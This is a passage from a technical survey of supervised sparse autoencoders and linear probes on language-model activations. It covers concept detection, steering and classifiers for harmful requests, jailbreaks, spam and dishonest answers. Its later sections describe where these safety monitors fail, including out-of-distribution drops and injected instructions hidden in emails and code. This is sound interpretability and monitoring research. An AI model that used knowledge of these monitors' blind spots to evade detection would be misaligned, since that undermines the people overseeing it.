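the same difference between averages that gives the refusal direction. If free latents already reconstruct part of this difference, $\mathbf{d}_1$ needs to supply only the rest. The latent could then detect the concept well but have a weak or misleading direction for steering. Leakage of the concept into free latents therefore matters even when detection is accurate.

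Rare concepts are kept out of an ordinary dictionary because a latent for one would reduce the loss by less than other latents would. Reserving a latent for the concept removes this competition, but the concept's frequency still affects how well the latent learns. For a concept found on one token in 10 million, a latent that always outputs that frequency has an average label loss of only about 0.0000017, so learning to detect the concept can reduce the loss by no more than that. When half the labelled examples are positive, the possible reduction is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Labels therefore do little for a rare concept unless they are combined with the sampling methods of the earlier sections.

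### Conditioning one latent on toxicity or style

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) used this approach on Llama 3 8B in *SCAR* (Sparse Conditioned Autoencoder). They added a label loss to one latent of a dictionary and left the language model unchanged. They tested toxicity, safety and writing style. The labels applied to whole prompts, so every token in a toxic prompt was labelled "toxic", including words such as "the". They oversampled the less common class so that the latent was trained on enough examples of both classes.

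The conditioned latent detected the concept, and adding or subtracting its decoder direction steered the model towards or away from it. The only comparison for detection was with a dictionary trained without the label loss. This comparison showed that supervision concentrated the concept in a known latent, but an ordinary classifier trained on the same labels might have detected the concept equally well.

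In *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, extended the method to many concepts at once. They again used Llama 3 8B, and their Guided Sparse Autoencoder gave each labelled concept its own latent. The toxicity data came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings with toxicity scores, which they split into two classes at a score of 0.5. The style data paired lines of Shakespeare with modern versions. The third dataset labelled individual words with 24 kinds of personal information, such as names, telephone numbers and passport numbers.

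They trained a separate dictionary of 24,576 latents on each dataset for 100 epochs (passes through the data), weighting reconstruction and labels equally. An ordinary dictionary trained on the same text served as the control, to separate the benefit of labels from that of targeted text. Both kinds kept 2,048 latents active per token, which is half the 4,096 numbers in each activation vector and far more than the 300 or fewer active per token in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. A person could hardly read a token's full list of active latents.

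For each of the 26 concepts, the most informative latent in the guided dictionary was the one the researchers had assigned to that concept. A decision tree needed an average of 41 latents from the ordinary dictionary to match the accuracy of that single latent, and more than 750 for IP addresses, user names and telephone numbers. Related concepts still overlapped a little in the guided dictionary. For instance, the latent for first names was weakly active on last names, and vice versa.

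### A score for how far one latent isolates a concept

The 2025 study also introduced the Feature Monosemanticity Score, which combines three measurements. Let $a_0$ be the accuracy of the best single latent at telling examples with the concept from examples without it, where 0.5 is chance. Remove that latent, and let $a_1$ be the accuracy of the best one remaining. The local score is

$$S_{\text{local}} = 2\,(a_0 - a_1).$$

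It reaches 1 if the best latent is perfect and every other latent is useless. The global score asks how much accuracy improves when a classifier may use more latents. If $c_i$ is the accuracy with $i$ of them, and $n$ is the number needed to classify almost perfectly, then

$$S_{\text{global}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - a_0).$$

The final score for a concept is $a_0\,(S_{\text{local}} + S_{\text{global}})/2$. In one example, the best latent of a public Llama 3 8B dictionary had an accuracy $a_0$ of 0.75, a local score of 0.10 and a global score of 0.79, so the final score was $0.75 \times 0.445$, or about 0.33.

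The guided dictionaries averaged 0.52 and the ordinary ones 0.27. A dictionary with no information about a concept would score 0.25, almost the same as the ordinary dictionaries' average. Its $a_0$ would be 0.5, its local score 0, and its global score 1, since extra latents would add nothing. Because of this baseline, the ratio between the two averages, which Härle and colleagues describe as nearly double, means little.

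The local score is more useful because it measures leakage. Halving it and subtracting the result from $a_0$ gives the accuracy of the best latent that remains once the supervised one is gone:

| Concept | Best latent, ordinary dictionary | Supervised latent | Best remaining latent, guided dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 69% | 78% | 71% |
| Shakespearean style | 69% | 89% | 72% |
| Personal information (average of 24 kinds) | 71% | 91% | about 72% |

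The best remaining latents were as accurate as the best ones in the ordinary dictionaries. Supervision therefore added a good latent for each concept without removing the concept from the others. Some of the remaining latents tracked cues for a concept. The second-best latent for toxicity, after the supervised one, was active only on swear words, and another latent identified Shakespearean style through words such as "shall". The figures also understate the leakage, since several remaining latents together could detect a concept better than any one alone.

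The score needs labels, so it cannot assess latents for concepts nobody has listed. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes an alternative that needs neither concept labels nor a separate embedding model.

### Adding labels to an existing dictionary

Härle and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing general dictionary with the label loss. The research group EleutherAI had trained it on 8.5 billion tokens, and the fine-tuning took only a few million. The table shows the results for 100 epochs at the higher of two learning rates:

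| Concept | Best latent before | Best latent after | Loss recovered before | Loss recovered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 79% | 83% | 99.1% | 97.6% |
| Shakespearean style | 81% | 86% | 99.1% | 97.7% |
| Personal information | 64% | 76% | 99.1% | 89.7% |

Before any supervision, the general dictionary had a latent that detected toxicity with 79% accuracy. The supervised latent in the dictionary trained from scratch reached 78%. If the two tests were equivalent, a large general dictionary detected toxicity, which is common in web text, as well as a dictionary trained with labels. For personal information, the general dictionary's best latents averaged 64%, against 91% for the supervised latents trained from scratch. Labels seem to help most when the general dictionary has no good latent for the concept.

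Loss recovered also fell most for personal information, by more than nine percentage points. Härle and colleagues describe overall performance as comparable, which fits the first two datasets better than the third. In their earlier tests, a larger weight on the labels isolated concepts better but made reconstruction slightly worse.

### Steering with the supervised direction

To steer Llama, they added the supervised latent's decoder direction to its activations, scaled to match the activations' length. The success score averages two ratings of the resulting text, one for the concept and one for writing quality, which a language model judged.

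| Method | Less toxicity | Shakespearean style | Both together | Less personal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Difference between averages | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary dictionary | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Guided dictionary | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

The guided dictionary did best or tied for best in every column. It beat the difference between averages, which requires no dictionary, by 0.01 on toxicity and tied with it on the combined task. This is roughly what the earlier derivation predicts, since the two directions should be similar when little of the concept leaks. Computing the averages also took only 120 labelled examples for toxicity and 20 for Shakespearean style, while training the guided dictionary took 100 passes through its labelled training set.

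The lead was larger for personal information, but the effect is hard to judge from the overall score. The concept rating for personal information is the reduction in privacy violations, which is zero without steering, so the unsteered score of 0.41 implies a writing score of 0.82. If steering left the writing equally good, the steered score of 0.53 corresponds to a reduction of only 24%. The researchers reached 0.53 by using a steering strength three times the top of the range they call practical.

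The method also lowered toxicity by 93% on Gemma 2 9B and by 86% on Llama 3 70B, although grammar and spelling became about 12% worse on the 70B model. The continuations can be odd even when polite. In one prompt about a quarrel, Llama originally followed "stupid" with an insult, but after steering it produced "stupid visitor".

### Six reserved latents for six kinds of fact

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, added a term that directly discourages leakage. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented biographies of 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They then trained a dictionary on the model's activations at the last token of questions such as "Where was Alice born?". The dictionary had 10,000 free latents and six reserved ones, called slots, one for each of these attributes.

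Training began with 100 epochs of reconstruction alone. Another 500 epochs used the full loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\perp} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}.$$

If a question concerns relation $r$ and the slots have values $z_1, \dots, z_6$, the label term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\log\frac{e^{z_r}}{\sum_{j=1}^{6} e^{z_j}},$$

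which is low when the right slot is much more active than the other five. $\mathcal{L}_{\perp}$ is the sum of the squared covariances between each slot and each free latent, so it penalises free latents that rise and fall with a slot. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ trains a small network to predict the first token of the answer from the value of the correct slot.

The results depended strongly on the layer. At layer 0, the most active slot matched the relation on only 24% of test questions, compared with 17% (one in six) expected by chance. At layer 6, it matched on all of them, and on 91% of questions with wordings not in the training data.

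Yang and colleagues then tested whether the slots could change the answers. They asked GPT-2 about one relation for a person, added the decoder direction of another relation's slot, and counted a success if the model gave that person's correct answer for the second relation. In one case, the answer changed from a birth date to "Wesleyan University", which the person had attended. At layer 6, this worked 54% of the time when the direction was added at a strength of 1, 85% at 2, and only 23% at 10. The abstract gives a success rate of 94.8%, but the detailed results give 84.7%, which agrees with the 154 failures counted in about 1,000 attempts. In three quarters of those failures, the model gave a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong university.

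Removing each term in turn shows what leakage does:

| Training | Right slot on new wordings | Successful swaps at the best strength |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 91% | 85% |
| Without the label term | 17% | 5% |
| Without the covariance penalty | 69% | 5% |
| Without the answer term | 17% | 72% |

Without the covariance penalty, the slots still identified most relations but had almost no control over the answers. The encoder and decoder have separate roles, so a slot could detect a relation while free latents supply its direction, which would explain this failure. Without the answer term, the slots no longer identified the relations. Their decoder directions could still change most answers, but only at 50 times the strength. It is unclear why detection collapsed, since the label term was still part of the loss.

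The covariance penalty does not remove all overlap. It penalizes only linear relationships between one slot and one free latent, and it does not compare the slots with one another. Yang and colleagues measure overlap among slots with the mutual information gap, which is the difference between how much information the two most informative slots carry about a relation, divided by the relation's entropy. The gap would be about 0.93 if six equally common relations each switched on only their own slot, but the measured average was 0.17. The label term allows this overlap because it depends only on the differences between slot values. For example, (2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10) give the same loss.

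This also limits what can be learned from the test about rare concepts. Every training question concerned one of the six relations, so the dictionary was never trained on text that involved none of them. Nearly all the text a rare-concept detector processes lacks the concept, and nothing in the label term would keep a slot inactive on that text. The binary loss in the guided dictionaries, by contrast, trains latents to stay off, and the latents for personal information were inactive on words without such a label.

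Accurate detection also did not give control on a harder task. Yang and colleagues tested two-step questions, such as who is the classmate of someone's mentor, using 20 relations and 100,000 free latents. The slots identified the relation correctly at both steps every time, but swaps succeeded in only 7.9% of attempts, compared with at most 2.7% for an ordinary dictionary. Yang and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on computation spread over many earlier tokens, which a change at one token and one layer cannot redirect.

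### Training the labelled part first

Ding, Chen and colleagues (*Concept-SAE*, 2025) reversed the order of training for image models. They first trained a labelled module to represent concepts such as beards and eyes, then froze it and trained 36 free units to reconstruct what the module missed. This resembles a residual dictionary, with the labelled module in place of the general dictionary.

Ding and colleagues argue that labelling only whether a concept is present gives too little information, so the rest of the concept ends up in the free units. Their method therefore gives each concept both a presence score and a map of where it appears in the image. When trained on facial concepts, the labelled module had a reconstruction error 1.4 to 1.5 times as high on the background as on the face, while an earlier method reconstructed both about equally well. This suggests that the labelled units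 mainly represent the face, but it does not measure how much of a concept the free units contain. Text has no direct equivalent of these maps, although word-level labels serve a similar purpose.

Other variants mostly apply the same principle in different settings. *Resilient Multi-Concept Steering in LLMs via Enhanced Sparse "Conditioned" Autoencoders* extends SCAR to steering several concepts. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2026) work on models that combine images and text, and separately measure how interpretable a latent is and how well it steers.

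### A dictionary computed entirely from labels

A fully supervised dictionary has no free latents. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) computed such dictionaries for one grammatical task in GPT-2 Small. The input is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name to be predicted, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

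For each value $v$ of an attribute $a$, they averaged the activations over all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average:

$$\mathbf{u}_{a=v} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x} \mid a = v] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}].$$

The reconstruction of any activation is the overall average plus three of these vectors, one for each attribute. To change the predicted name from Mary to Anna inside the model, they subtracted the vector for Mary and added the one for Anna. As a benchmark, they instead replaced the activations with those from a sentence that contained Anna. The model's predictions after the two kinds of edit agreed more than 80% of the time.

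Averaging works here because the attributes are independent of one another. Suppose instead that concept A adds (1, 0) to the activations and concept B adds (0, 1), and that B occurs in 90% of examples with A and 10% of those without it. The difference between the averages for A is then (1, 0.8), which is A's vector plus 0.8 of B's. For the general case, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the attributes together by least squares, which would recover (1, 0) in this example. This requires labels for B too, so it does not help with a correlation nobody has noticed, such as the one between academic formatting and harmless prompts in Anthropic's data.

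Makelov and colleagues used the labelled dictionaries as a benchmark for unsupervised ones, some trained on sentences from the task and others on OpenWebText. For each edit, they limited how many latents they could remove or add, then used a greedy search to bring the activations as close as possible to those from a sentence that had the new attribute. With up to six changes, the task-trained dictionaries could alter the order of the names and, to a small extent, the predicted name, whereas a labelled edit replaces a single vector. The OpenWebText dictionaries often needed 32 or more changes, and did about as well as task-trained ones with random decoder directions. Matching the training text to the task helped a great deal, as it did for refusal, but labels gave much finer control.

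They also found that dictionaries can miss a concept for reasons unrelated to its rarity. In one part of the model, the activations represent both the predicted name and the repeated name, with the predicted name slightly stronger. Across a wide range of settings, the task-trained dictionaries learned latents for many of the predicted names but few of the repeated ones. When the researchers weakened the predicted names in the activations, latents for the repeated names appeared. More training text would not have fixed this, because every sentence contains both names. Averaging over labelled examples, however, finds the weaker concept just as easily as the stronger one.

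The method works only where a few attributes account for nearly everything relevant in the activations. Makelov and colleagues found that the choice of attributes was crucial even for these simple sentences. No one could label all the attributes of ordinary web text, so the other methods keep free latents.

### Whose concept the latent follows

A label loss finds a direction that predicts the label, whether or not the language model uses that direction. The scores in RealToxicityPrompts come from Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, and Härle and colleagues used the same classifier to judge the steered text in their toxicity experiments. Their latent may therefore track what Perspective scores as toxic, including its mistakes, rather than toxicity itself, and the steering test would not reveal the difference. Ding and colleagues also warn that errors in their automatically generated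 labels could impose the wrong meaning on the model they study.

Intervening on a latent tests its label better than checking whether the latent detects the concept. The swaps in AlignSAE show that GPT-2 responds to the slot directions roughly as their labels imply, and the edits by Makelov and colleagues match the effect of changing the sentence itself. But Yang and colleagues caution that each slot matches one relation because of their training objective, and that this need not reflect how the model organises its knowledge. In their two-step task, the slots learned to identify the relations well before GPT-2 could answer new questions correctly. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had organised the concepts before it could use them. It could also mean that the slots were detecting the relation's name in the question, which a supervised latent can do even if the model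 doesn't use that information.

Makelov and colleagues prove that if an attribute cannot be read linearly from the activations, the vectors they compute for it by averaging shrink to zero as the number of examples grows. A concept that an annotator made up would therefore get no direction unless it correlates with something the model represents, but such correlations are easy to find for most human labels.

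### How many labels a rare concept needs

None of these studies measured how results change as the number of positive examples falls. The nearest evidence comes from a larger AlignSAE experiment, which used 91 relations from FB15K, a public collection of facts, with at most 90 subjects per relation. The correct slot was the most active on 98.7% of training questions and 75.7% of new ones. Results were noticeably worse for two relations, which had only four and six subjects.

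*AxBench* (2025) introduces a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, and trains whole dictionaries of labelled directions on its data. The data has 144 synthetic training examples for each of 16,000 concepts, or about 2.3 million in total, which is practical only because a language model can write them. The concepts came from Gemma Scope, so an unsupervised dictionary had already found them.

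Finding real positives is the harder problem. To find 100 instances of a concept that occurs on one token in 10 million, an annotator would have to read about a billion tokens of random web text. Retrieval can greatly reduce that number, but then the labels cover only the kinds of examples that the search seeds retrieve. Oversampling a small set balances the loss without adding variety. Balancing also makes overfitting easy to miss, because a linear detector with 4,096 inputs can fit any labelling, even a random one, of up to 4,097 examples in general position. A perfect score on 50 positives and 2,000 negatives used in training is therefore no evidence that the latent has learned the concept.

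The same warning applies to a linear probe, because a supervised latent and a linear probe are nearly the same thing when used for detection. Training for reconstruction may stabilise a supervised latent by favouring directions that explain variation in the activations, but it may also move the latent away from the direction that best detects the concept. Neither study by Härle and colleagues included a linear probe among its detection methods. Yang and colleagues trained one on the two-step task, where it identified relations almost perfectly, but its directions produced fewer successful swaps than the slots did.

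A supervised latent has one practical advantage over a separate probe because it is part of a full reconstruction. Someone investigating an alarm can see which free latents were active on the same token and how much of the activation the labelled concept leaves unexplained. This helps only if the free latents are interpretable and the concept has not leaked into too many of them.

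## Comparing chat-trained dictionaries with linear probes on harmful requests

Most of the experiments described so far compared one dictionary with another. Someone with labelled examples can train a linear probe instead, so a targeted dictionary should also be compared with one. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published such a comparison for harmful requests, a task they chose because they thought dictionaries might do better on it. A classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents has less room to learn accidental patterns in its training data, so they expected it to handle new kinds of prompts better than a dense probe (a linear probe on all the raw activations).

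### The prompts

The classifiers used the activations of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, to predict whether a user intended harm. A prompt counted as harmful even if the model complied, so the task differs from predicting refusal.

The training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The team added jailbreaks, wordings meant to get past a model's safety training, to some of the harmful requests. It also placed some harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks that only required processing it, so a classifier could not rely on alarming words. The training set had 4,046 examples, and the validation set had 1,014 of the same kind.

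The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other collections, including one of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. These examples also used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that did not appear in training. When the jailbreaks varied in strength, the team put the weaker ones in the training set to make the test harder.

In an early version of the data, one of the latents that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, because Alpaca included questions and the harmful examples were all instructions. The team noticed this by reading the latents, then removed this and other formatting differences. The dense probe also benefited from the cleaning, so the final comparison slightly understates what the dictionary contributed.

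### Results for one latent and for twenty

The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution ones. No single latent could fit even the training prompts. A classifier with about 20 latents fitted them and did almost perfectly on the validation prompts, but it was distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. They got similar results whether they selected the latents by the difference in average activity between the classes or with an L1 penalty.

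Max-pooling the latents worked only slightly better than reading them at the last token of the user's turn, although max-pooling had made a large difference to Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers. The team suspects that Gemma's information about harmfulness is concentrated at that token, so pooling adds little.

### Training the dictionaries on chat data

The first dictionaries in the comparison came from Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind had trained them on the chat model's activations, but the text was pretraining data formatted as user prompts, with no replies from the model. Smith and colleagues suspected that these dictionaries lacked concepts specific to chat, so they trained new ones on conversations alone and fine-tuned the existing ones on conversations.

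Both methods improved detection by about the same amount. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap between latents and dense probes. The team recommends fine-tuning because it is easier, and used fine-tuned dictionaries for the rest of the study.

They then tried two ways of making the fine-tuning more effective. The first reset a share of the latents to random values before fine-tuning, in case the existing latents were all in use and could not adapt. The second added the probes' training prompts to the dictionary's training mix, repeating them a varying number of times. Neither made a significant difference to detection.

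The second result is a problem for targeted training, because the probe's own prompts are about as close to the task as data can be. If harmful intent had lacked a latent only because it was rare, adding these prompts should have helped. Suppose the prompts average 200 tokens, half are harmful, and the concept appears only on the last token of each harmful prompt. The concept then occurs on one in 400 tokens of the added text. If that text makes up 1% of the mix, the concept occurs on at least one in 40,000 tokens overall. This frequency is about three times the approximate cut-off for a dictionary with 131,000 live latents, the size the team used in a related experiment on chat data.

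The failure may have happened because existing latents, such as ones for violence, drugs and hacking, already covered most of the activations on harmful prompts. In that case, raising a concept's frequency cannot help much, although a label loss could. Noise may also explain the result. The team found it curious that so many variations on fine-tuning made no difference, and thought a larger set of probing data might reveal one.

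An unweighted average of explanation scores can overrate a dictionary with many narrow, readable latents and a few unreadable ones that are active on almost every token. Smith and colleagues therefore also weight each latent's score by how often the latent is active. This better reflects what a person would see on a typical token, but it gives almost no weight to latents for rare concepts. Someone targeting a rare concept would need to score its latents separately.

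### What the reconstruction loses

A classifier restricted to 20 latents might fail because the concept is spread over 200. To test whether the information was in the dictionary at all, the team trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations. The score of such a probe, with direction $\mathbf{v}$, is

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i),$$

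so every active latent can contribute. The table shows how much lower these probes scored than probes on the original activations:

| Dictionary | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Probes trained on the dictionary's reconstructions did nearly as well as probes trained on the original activations when the test prompts resembled the training data, but clearly worse on out-of-distribution prompts. This suggests that the dictionary kept enough cues to separate the training classes but lost some of the information that remains useful when the wording changes. The test is imperfect because a probe trained on reconstructions may learn different cues. Training a probe on reconstructions of the out-of-distribution prompts would show whether the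 information was still there.

Fine-tuning recovered only about a fifth of this loss, but it closed half the gap for classifiers on latents. Much of its benefit may therefore have come from concentrating information in fewer latents, and only a little from preserving more of it.

The team offers four explanations for the gap and expects several to apply. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. The dictionary may have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form, or missed some of them. The dictionary may also represent misleading cues as well as it represents useful ones, so choosing a few latents would not protect against the misleading ones. Further targeting could help with distorted or missing concepts, but not with a concept that has no compact form in the model.

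After this study and similar results elsewhere, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but still considered them useful for exploring data and unexplained behaviour.

### When labelled examples are scarce

The DeepMind probes had thousands of examples, but a rare concept may have only a few. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether latents help when examples are scarce, using general dictionaries and 113 datasets on subjects from front-page headlines to logical entailment. For each dataset, they chose the best of five ordinary methods on validation data and recorded its test AUC. They then added classifiers on 16 or 128 latents to the options and chose again. If latents were useful, the second AUC should be higher on average.

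With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure chose latents for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The researchers then varied the conditions:

| Condition | Range tested | Average benefit from latents |
|---|---|---|
| Few training examples | 2 to 1,024 | None |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive | None |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | None |

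In the scarce and unbalanced settings, the procedure sometimes picked latents for as many as 40 datasets, but this did not raise the average score. In the setting with wrong labels, the validation data was also unreliable, so the researchers directly compared one classifier using 128 latents with logistic regression.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes early results in which SAE probes seemed to have an advantage on noisy datasets. That advantage came from taking whichever method had the highest test score. When the researchers had to choose a method using validation data, as a user would, they could not reliably tell which was better.

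These experiments limit the number of labels, but not how often the concept appears in the dictionary's training text. A general dictionary may well have latents for sport or grammar, so if latents don't help with those concepts, they are unlikely to help with one the dictionary never learned. A targeted dictionary might do better, but Kantamneni and colleagues did not train one. The lowest share of positive examples they used, 5%, is still 500 times the share for a concept found in one prompt in 10,000.

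Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested conditions closer to those of a rare concept. They trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples with either an equal number of negatives or far more. The larger negative sets had 1,750 examples for spam on Gemma 2 9B and 340 for dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Compared with balanced training, the extra negatives raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the improvement almost disappeared.

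They also measured recall, the share of positives detected, with the false-positive rate fixed at 1%. Recall at this rate matters more than AUC when the concept is rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate raises about 100 false alarms for each harmful request, even if it catches every harmful one. Extra negatives raised recall by 9 percentage points on spam and 3 on dishonesty, but recall fell by 3 points when the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails.

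Doubling the number of positives with examples written by GPT-4o mini helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. Using synthetic examples to increase the number ten or twenty times made the average probe worse, probably because it learned the generator's style, but probes on latents kept improving. The study does not test a dictionary trained for either task, and both concepts are much simpler than a novel form of deception.

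### Good latents that the search misses

A latent can also fail on new data even when the dictionary contains a better one. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested how well latents detect whether a question can be answered from the information given. They took Gemma Scope dictionaries of 131,000 latents for a chat version of Gemma 2 and used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages and questions, to search for good latents. On new SQuAD examples at layer 31, the best latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8, and a linear probe reached about 0.9.

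The researchers then tested the latents and the probe on other kinds of question. Several latents and the probe did well on equations with missing variables. On questions about the ages of real and invented celebrities, a few latents did well but the probe did badly. The best latents did poorly on yes/no questions. Combining latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent elsewhere.

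Searching each dataset separately produced a latent with an accuracy above 80% every time, including at layer 20, where the SQuAD latents had transferred worst. Luck is unlikely to explain this, since the best of 131,000 random latents would reach only about 60% on the smallest dataset. The dictionary therefore had useful latents for each kind of question, but a search on SQuAD did not find them. The results do not show whether the dictionary lacked a general latent for answerability or whether the model itself treats these cases separately.

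For targeted training, a low score for the chosen latents is therefore not enough to conclude that the dictionary needs more data, because a search with more varied examples might find suitable latents it already has. Labels from one setting can also pick out a latent that works only in that setting, as seed examples can in retrieval.

### Later tests and partial reversals

Dense probes have since looked less impressive. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary text, then tested classifiers on each dataset after training on the others. On Llama 3.1 8B, the dense probe's AUC was 0.996 in an ordinary test but 0.912 on datasets it had not seen. A classifier on general latents scored 0.838. The order varied between models when Fomin measured accuracy:

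| Language model | Dense probe | Classifier on latents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.3% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.0% | 81.2% |

On Gemma the result reverses, with latents more accurate than the dense probe, but this may be partly due to where the threshold was set. Fomin reports an AUC of 0.920 for dense probes on that model, slightly higher than on Llama 3.1 8B, so the probe seems to have ranked prompts well despite its low accuracy. Fomin reports no corresponding AUC for the latents. The gap on Llama 3.1 8B also depends heavily on one large dataset of malicious instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, where latents scored 26% and the dense probe 63%. Latents were more accurate on 9 of the 17 datasets in the final comparison.

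*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also found that a threshold set on one dataset does not transfer to another. On an independent set of prompts, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The near-perfect AUC in the DeepMind study therefore does not guarantee a low false-alarm rate in use, even though that study's test included such prompts.

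In the OpenAI study *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that probes using latents beat raw-activation probes in most of their monitoring tasks when little compute was available at inference. With more compute, describing the task to the model in a prompt and then applying a probe worked better than either the prompt or a probe alone. The company Goodfire found that latents helped when some labels were wrong in a task of detecting personal information, a benefit that Kantamneni and colleagues did not find. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that such results need not conflict, because the studies differ in their pooling, choice of latents, classifiers and baselines.

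Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that superposition can also make linear probes fail. For example, suppose three concepts share two dimensions, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. We train a probe for concept 1 on positive examples that contain concepts 1 and 2, whose activations add up to $(0.5, 0.87)$, and negative examples that contain concepts 2 and 3, whose activations add up to $(-1, 0)$. The probe's direction is the difference between these, $(1.5, 0.87)$, along which the positive examples score about 1.5 and the negative ones about −1.5. A new text with concepts 1 and 3 has activations $(0.5, -0.87)$ and scores about 0, on the boundary, even though concept 1 is fully present.

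A method given all three directions could still identify the right pair by assuming that few concepts were active. In simulations with the true directions, this approach recovered new combinations almost perfectly. Ordinary dictionaries did worse, even when their encoder was replaced with a separate search for the best latents on each input. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the learned decoder directions. On Pythia-70M, however, a dictionary they trained with such a search beat probes on raw activations. For rare concepts, these results suggest that more examples will help only if the dictionary learns accurate directions from them.

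### Whether sparse probing tests a dictionary

Sam Marks, whose team introduced SHIFT, disagreed with how the DeepMind researchers interpreted their result. He argued that even a dictionary that split activations perfectly into understandable latents, with nothing missing, might not beat dense probes on new data. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is a separate question from how good the dictionary is.

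Suppose harmful intent covers 50 equally common kinds of request, each with its own direction in the model and its own latent in a perfect dictionary. The best single latent detects 2% of harmful requests, for an AUC of 0.51. Twenty latents detect 40%, for an AUC of 0.70. A dense probe can add all 50 directions and detect every request. The classifier on latents does badly here only because the number of latents is capped.

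Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind study, replied that dictionaries should be useful for tasks people care about, and that detecting harmful intent is one of them. He would have been satisfied with a score slightly below the dense probe's, but he took a large gap to mean that the dictionary had not found the right concepts. He reasoned that either harmful intent is not a true concept in the model, or the dictionary had failed to learn it. He added that this experiment was only one of several disappointing applications and known flaws that had lowered his opinion of dictionaries.

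Marks's objection applies to the results for one latent and for 20, but not to the probes on the reconstruction. These probes can use every latent, and a dictionary with no reconstruction error would score exactly as well as the raw activations. The loss of 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar prompts therefore suggests a fault in the dictionary, although it does not identify a missing concept.

Synthetic data allows another check because the true concepts are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes for the 4,096 most common features in their synthetic benchmark. The probes had an average F1 of 0.97, compared with about 0.88 for the best dictionary design tested. Each target is a single true feature, so the gap cannot come from a human label that combines many concepts. This supports Nanda's view that dictionaries learn some concepts badly, though these features are common and the probes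 were trained with labels for every one.

A commenter on the Kantamneni study raised a related objection: the study used the same layer for every dataset, but a model may represent some concepts compactly only at another layer. A dense probe can compensate by combining many weak cues, while a classifier on a few latents cannot. A respondent accepted the point in principle but doubted that it made much difference. The issue also affects later dictionary research because, as Chanin describes, the 113 datasets have become a standard benchmark.

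Marks thinks a fairer test would let a person choose which latents a classifier may use, based on their understanding of the latents, as SHIFT does. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three tasks with a distribution shift. They had a language model rank eight latents by relevance, then compared a classifier using all eight with one using only the most relevant. The smaller classifier's AUC was 0.024 higher on one task and 0.052 higher on another, but these gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift. The latent kept for the first task was the "living room" latent that worked poorly in French, so choosing the most relevant latent did not make the classifier generalise.

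## What targeting gives up compared with unsupervised discovery

Much of the early interest in dictionaries came from the prospect of finding concepts that nobody had named, whereas a probing test starts from a named concept. Targeting could make such discoveries less likely, because a researcher usually has to name something before choosing a domain, a seed passage or a label.

### Three hopes for a dictionary

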